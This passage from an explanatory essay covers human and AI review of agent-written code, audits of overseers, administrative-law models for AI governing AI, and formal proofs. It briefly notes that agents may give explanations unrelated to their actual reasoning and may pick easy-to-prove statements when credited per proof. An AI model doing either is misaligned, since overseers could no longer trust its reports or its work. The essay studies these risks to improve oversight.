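The shop's accountant can't read code, but she knows that local law taxes the purchase and not the card. She would notice if an agent's plan got this backwards, but an engineer reading the code might not. The approved plan also makes later explanations easier, because it records what the shop wanted and who agreed to it. And it gives the owner influence at the stage where Photoroom says she needs it.

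But the criteria, like tests, cover only what somebody thought to include. Somebody also has to check that the finished code follows the plan. If the agent also writes the plan and it runs to 30 pages, people may approve it as carelessly as they approved the code.

Neither Anthropic nor Google Cloud reports how many faults teams had before and after moving to this kind of review. Google Cloud warns of "approval fatigue". Its reviewers get an AI-written guide to each change that lists what might break, which saves them time, but they may check only what it mentions.

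### Checking the overseers

A company that relies on people's approval can check whether that approval does any good. One measure is the override rate, or how often the overseer rejects the AI's recommendations. A low rate may mean that the overseer is careless or that the AI is excellent, so the measure is more useful alongside a random audit.

Suppose the AI reviewers recommend 10,000 changes and the shop's engineer stops 10 of them. A colleague then examines a random sample of 300 approved changes and finds six faulty. At that rate, about 200 of the approved changes are faulty. Even if the engineer was right all ten times, she caught 10 faults out of about 210, or less than 5%. Because the sample is small, the true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, but even at 0.7% she caught only about one fault in eight.

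Approval speed is easier to measure. At 500 lines an hour, reading a 200-line change takes 24 minutes, so an engineer who approves it in 40 seconds hasn't read it. She may have had a good reason, such as comparing a list of tax totals instead. Once she knows that her employer times her reviews, she can also leave the change open on her screen without reading it.

The Claude Code team collects similar figures for the opposite purpose, to reduce the time people spend on review without causing more reverts or incidents. Wang and the two co-authors track how many human approvals and comments each change receives and how long it waits for a person. A fall in reviewing time that would worry another company could therefore be a good result for this team.

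AI reviewers need checking too. paddo admits he has never scored his own AI reviewers and doesn't know whether one of them, Grok, is worth having. About a quarter of the problems his second reviewers reported were false.

A company can also require overseers to give written reasons. A sentence on why a change is safe gives a later investigator somewhere to start and takes a little more thought than clicking to approve, although an overseer can now ask an agent to write it for her.

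### When AI may govern AI

Governments had to supervise experts they couldn't fully follow long before AI. The US Congress creates agencies partly because their staff know more than legislators do about subjects such as air pollution, and judges then have to review the agencies' decisions, which they might not be able to make themselves. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law, the rules that grew out of this supervision.

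Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. By this standard, telling an AI reviewer to "approve safe changes" is too vague, and "approve a change if it leaves the total of every past order the same" is much better. In 2024 the Supreme Court also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them power. At OpenAI, by contrast, Codex decides for itself when a change needs human judgement.

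Second, some matters may be too important to delegate to AI. Caputo suggests that people might have to design the critical risk thresholds for AI and the rules for autonomous military AI, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that does so.

Third, agencies have to consider all the evidence and give reasons for their decisions. A court can check that they did so even if it can't tell whether the decision was right. The reasons must be the agency's actual ones, not justifications it thought of afterwards. Fourth, people affected by a proposed rule can comment on it, and they often know things the agency doesn't.

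Under these rules, an AI system could govern other AI systems to a limited extent. Caputo would let it work out when a model needs a full safety evaluation, given clear guidance, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject its threshold. He thinks it could also decide how a company divides its limited capacity for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would have to explain its choices, and a person would approve any very large shift.

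The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest for AI to meet. An agent can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, hopes that techniques for examining a model's inner workings and written reasoning could eventually provide a better guarantee of true reasons than we get from human officials. But these techniques are not yet reliable enough for companies to depend on. The comparison is also imperfect because judges are independent of the agencies they review, while a company usually controls its own AI reviewers.

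Such procedures can also become a burden. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble to explain the change. Caputo argues that procedures meant to help outsiders understand the government have accumulated until they make it harder to understand.

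Overseers can also give up because the subject is too technical. Caputo quotes Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during deliberations over a case involving emissions modelling, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A manager with a long technical report from an AI agent may be tempted to defer to the agent in the same way.

For government agencies that use AI, Caputo proposes three changes:

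- A dossier would record each system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions.
- An agency would have to repeat the legal process if updating a model amounted to changing the rule it applies.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, instead of deferring to their expertise.

One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so oversight costs would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The vendor in the Munich case could use such a dossier to show which model had approved the update and how often that model caught access faults in tests, but not why it missed the fault in this update.

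### Proof in place of reading

A company can prove some properties of its software instead of having people read the code to check them. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years, and verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. An AI agent that writes the proofs could greatly reduce that work.

A proof of this kind starts with a precise statement about a program, for example that no input can make it read memory it shouldn't. The agent then writes a chain of logical steps from the program's code to that statement, and separate software, called a checker, checks every step. If any step doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof. People therefore don't have to trust the agent or read the steps, but they do have to trust the checker.

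A test covers only the inputs somebody tries, whereas a proof covers every input within its terms, which can be narrow. A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program does one thing at a time. It wouldn't rule out a crash on a larger input, or a wrong answer from a program that runs without crashing.

Somebody must also judge whether the statement is the right one to prove. The shop could prove that the tax on an order never exceeds the legal rate, but a program that charges no tax would pass. It could prove that the program taxes every taxable sale exactly once, but if the statement counts buying a gift card as a taxable sale, a program that satisfies it will overcharge customers. Proving that nobody can open a file from a closed account would not have helped the vendor, because the update stopped accounts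 from closing.

A person can read a short statement about memory errors in a minute, but a complete description of what a program should do is much longer. seL4's was about 4,900 lines, compared with about 8,700 lines of code. Proof can therefore reduce how much people have to read, but they still have to read some. An agent that gets credit for each finished proof may also choose statements that are easy to prove.

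Of these arrangements, proof best prevents the faults it covers. It can also help explain a failure, because an investigator can rule out whatever the proof excludes. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, successful verification doesn't mean that any person understands the system. Proof also doesn't compensate the customer, though a vendor with a proof might be more willing to offer a warranty.

### Preserving understanding

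Someone has to understand the shop's tax rules and software well enough to choose what to prove, write the criteria and question an agent's report. Employees used to pick up much of that understanding while writing and reviewing code. At a client of the consultancy Atomic Object, approval from an AI tool is now enough to merge a change. In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer regrets losing a way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system and to practise explaining technical preferences.

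Companies can try to replace what they lose with explanations written for people. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping one shared body of evidence and presenting it differently to each audience. The shop's accountant would see which sales the software taxes, and the engineer would see how refunds use the same rules. But explanations don't always teach people much. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped students learn. So an agent might teach the engineer more by asking her to guess the cause of a fault before revealing it than by giving her a summary.

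They also suggest spreading expertise among several people and testing each handover. When an engineer leaves, her successor would have to show that he can do what she did. Zhu and colleagues warn that successors can pass such tests with rehearsed answers. The shop could guard against this by planting a different fault each time.

Other industries already use practice without automation to counter deskilling. Since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. If eight engineers each worked without AI for four hours a week, the shop would give up 32 hours, or most of one engineer's working week. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because nobody seems to have measured how much practice programmers need to keep their skills. Engineers may also resent doing slowly what an agent could finish in minutes, and the manager would probably cancel those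 hours first when under pressure.

A company can also limit which changes it makes without a person reading them. The shop might require a person to understand every change to payments, access rights and data deletion, and let agents approve the rest. Cheek would probably call this a bottleneck, and for payments it would be one. The shop would release some fixes later and might lose sales to a competitor with looser review rules.

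Faults that start outside the protected code are a harder problem. If an agent changes a shared date function, accounts may stop closing on time even though nobody has changed the files that control access. The shop would have to protect everything those files depend on, and the list of protected code would grow with the software. Its engineers would need to review the list regularly, and someone other than the manager responsible for release dates should decide what to remove.
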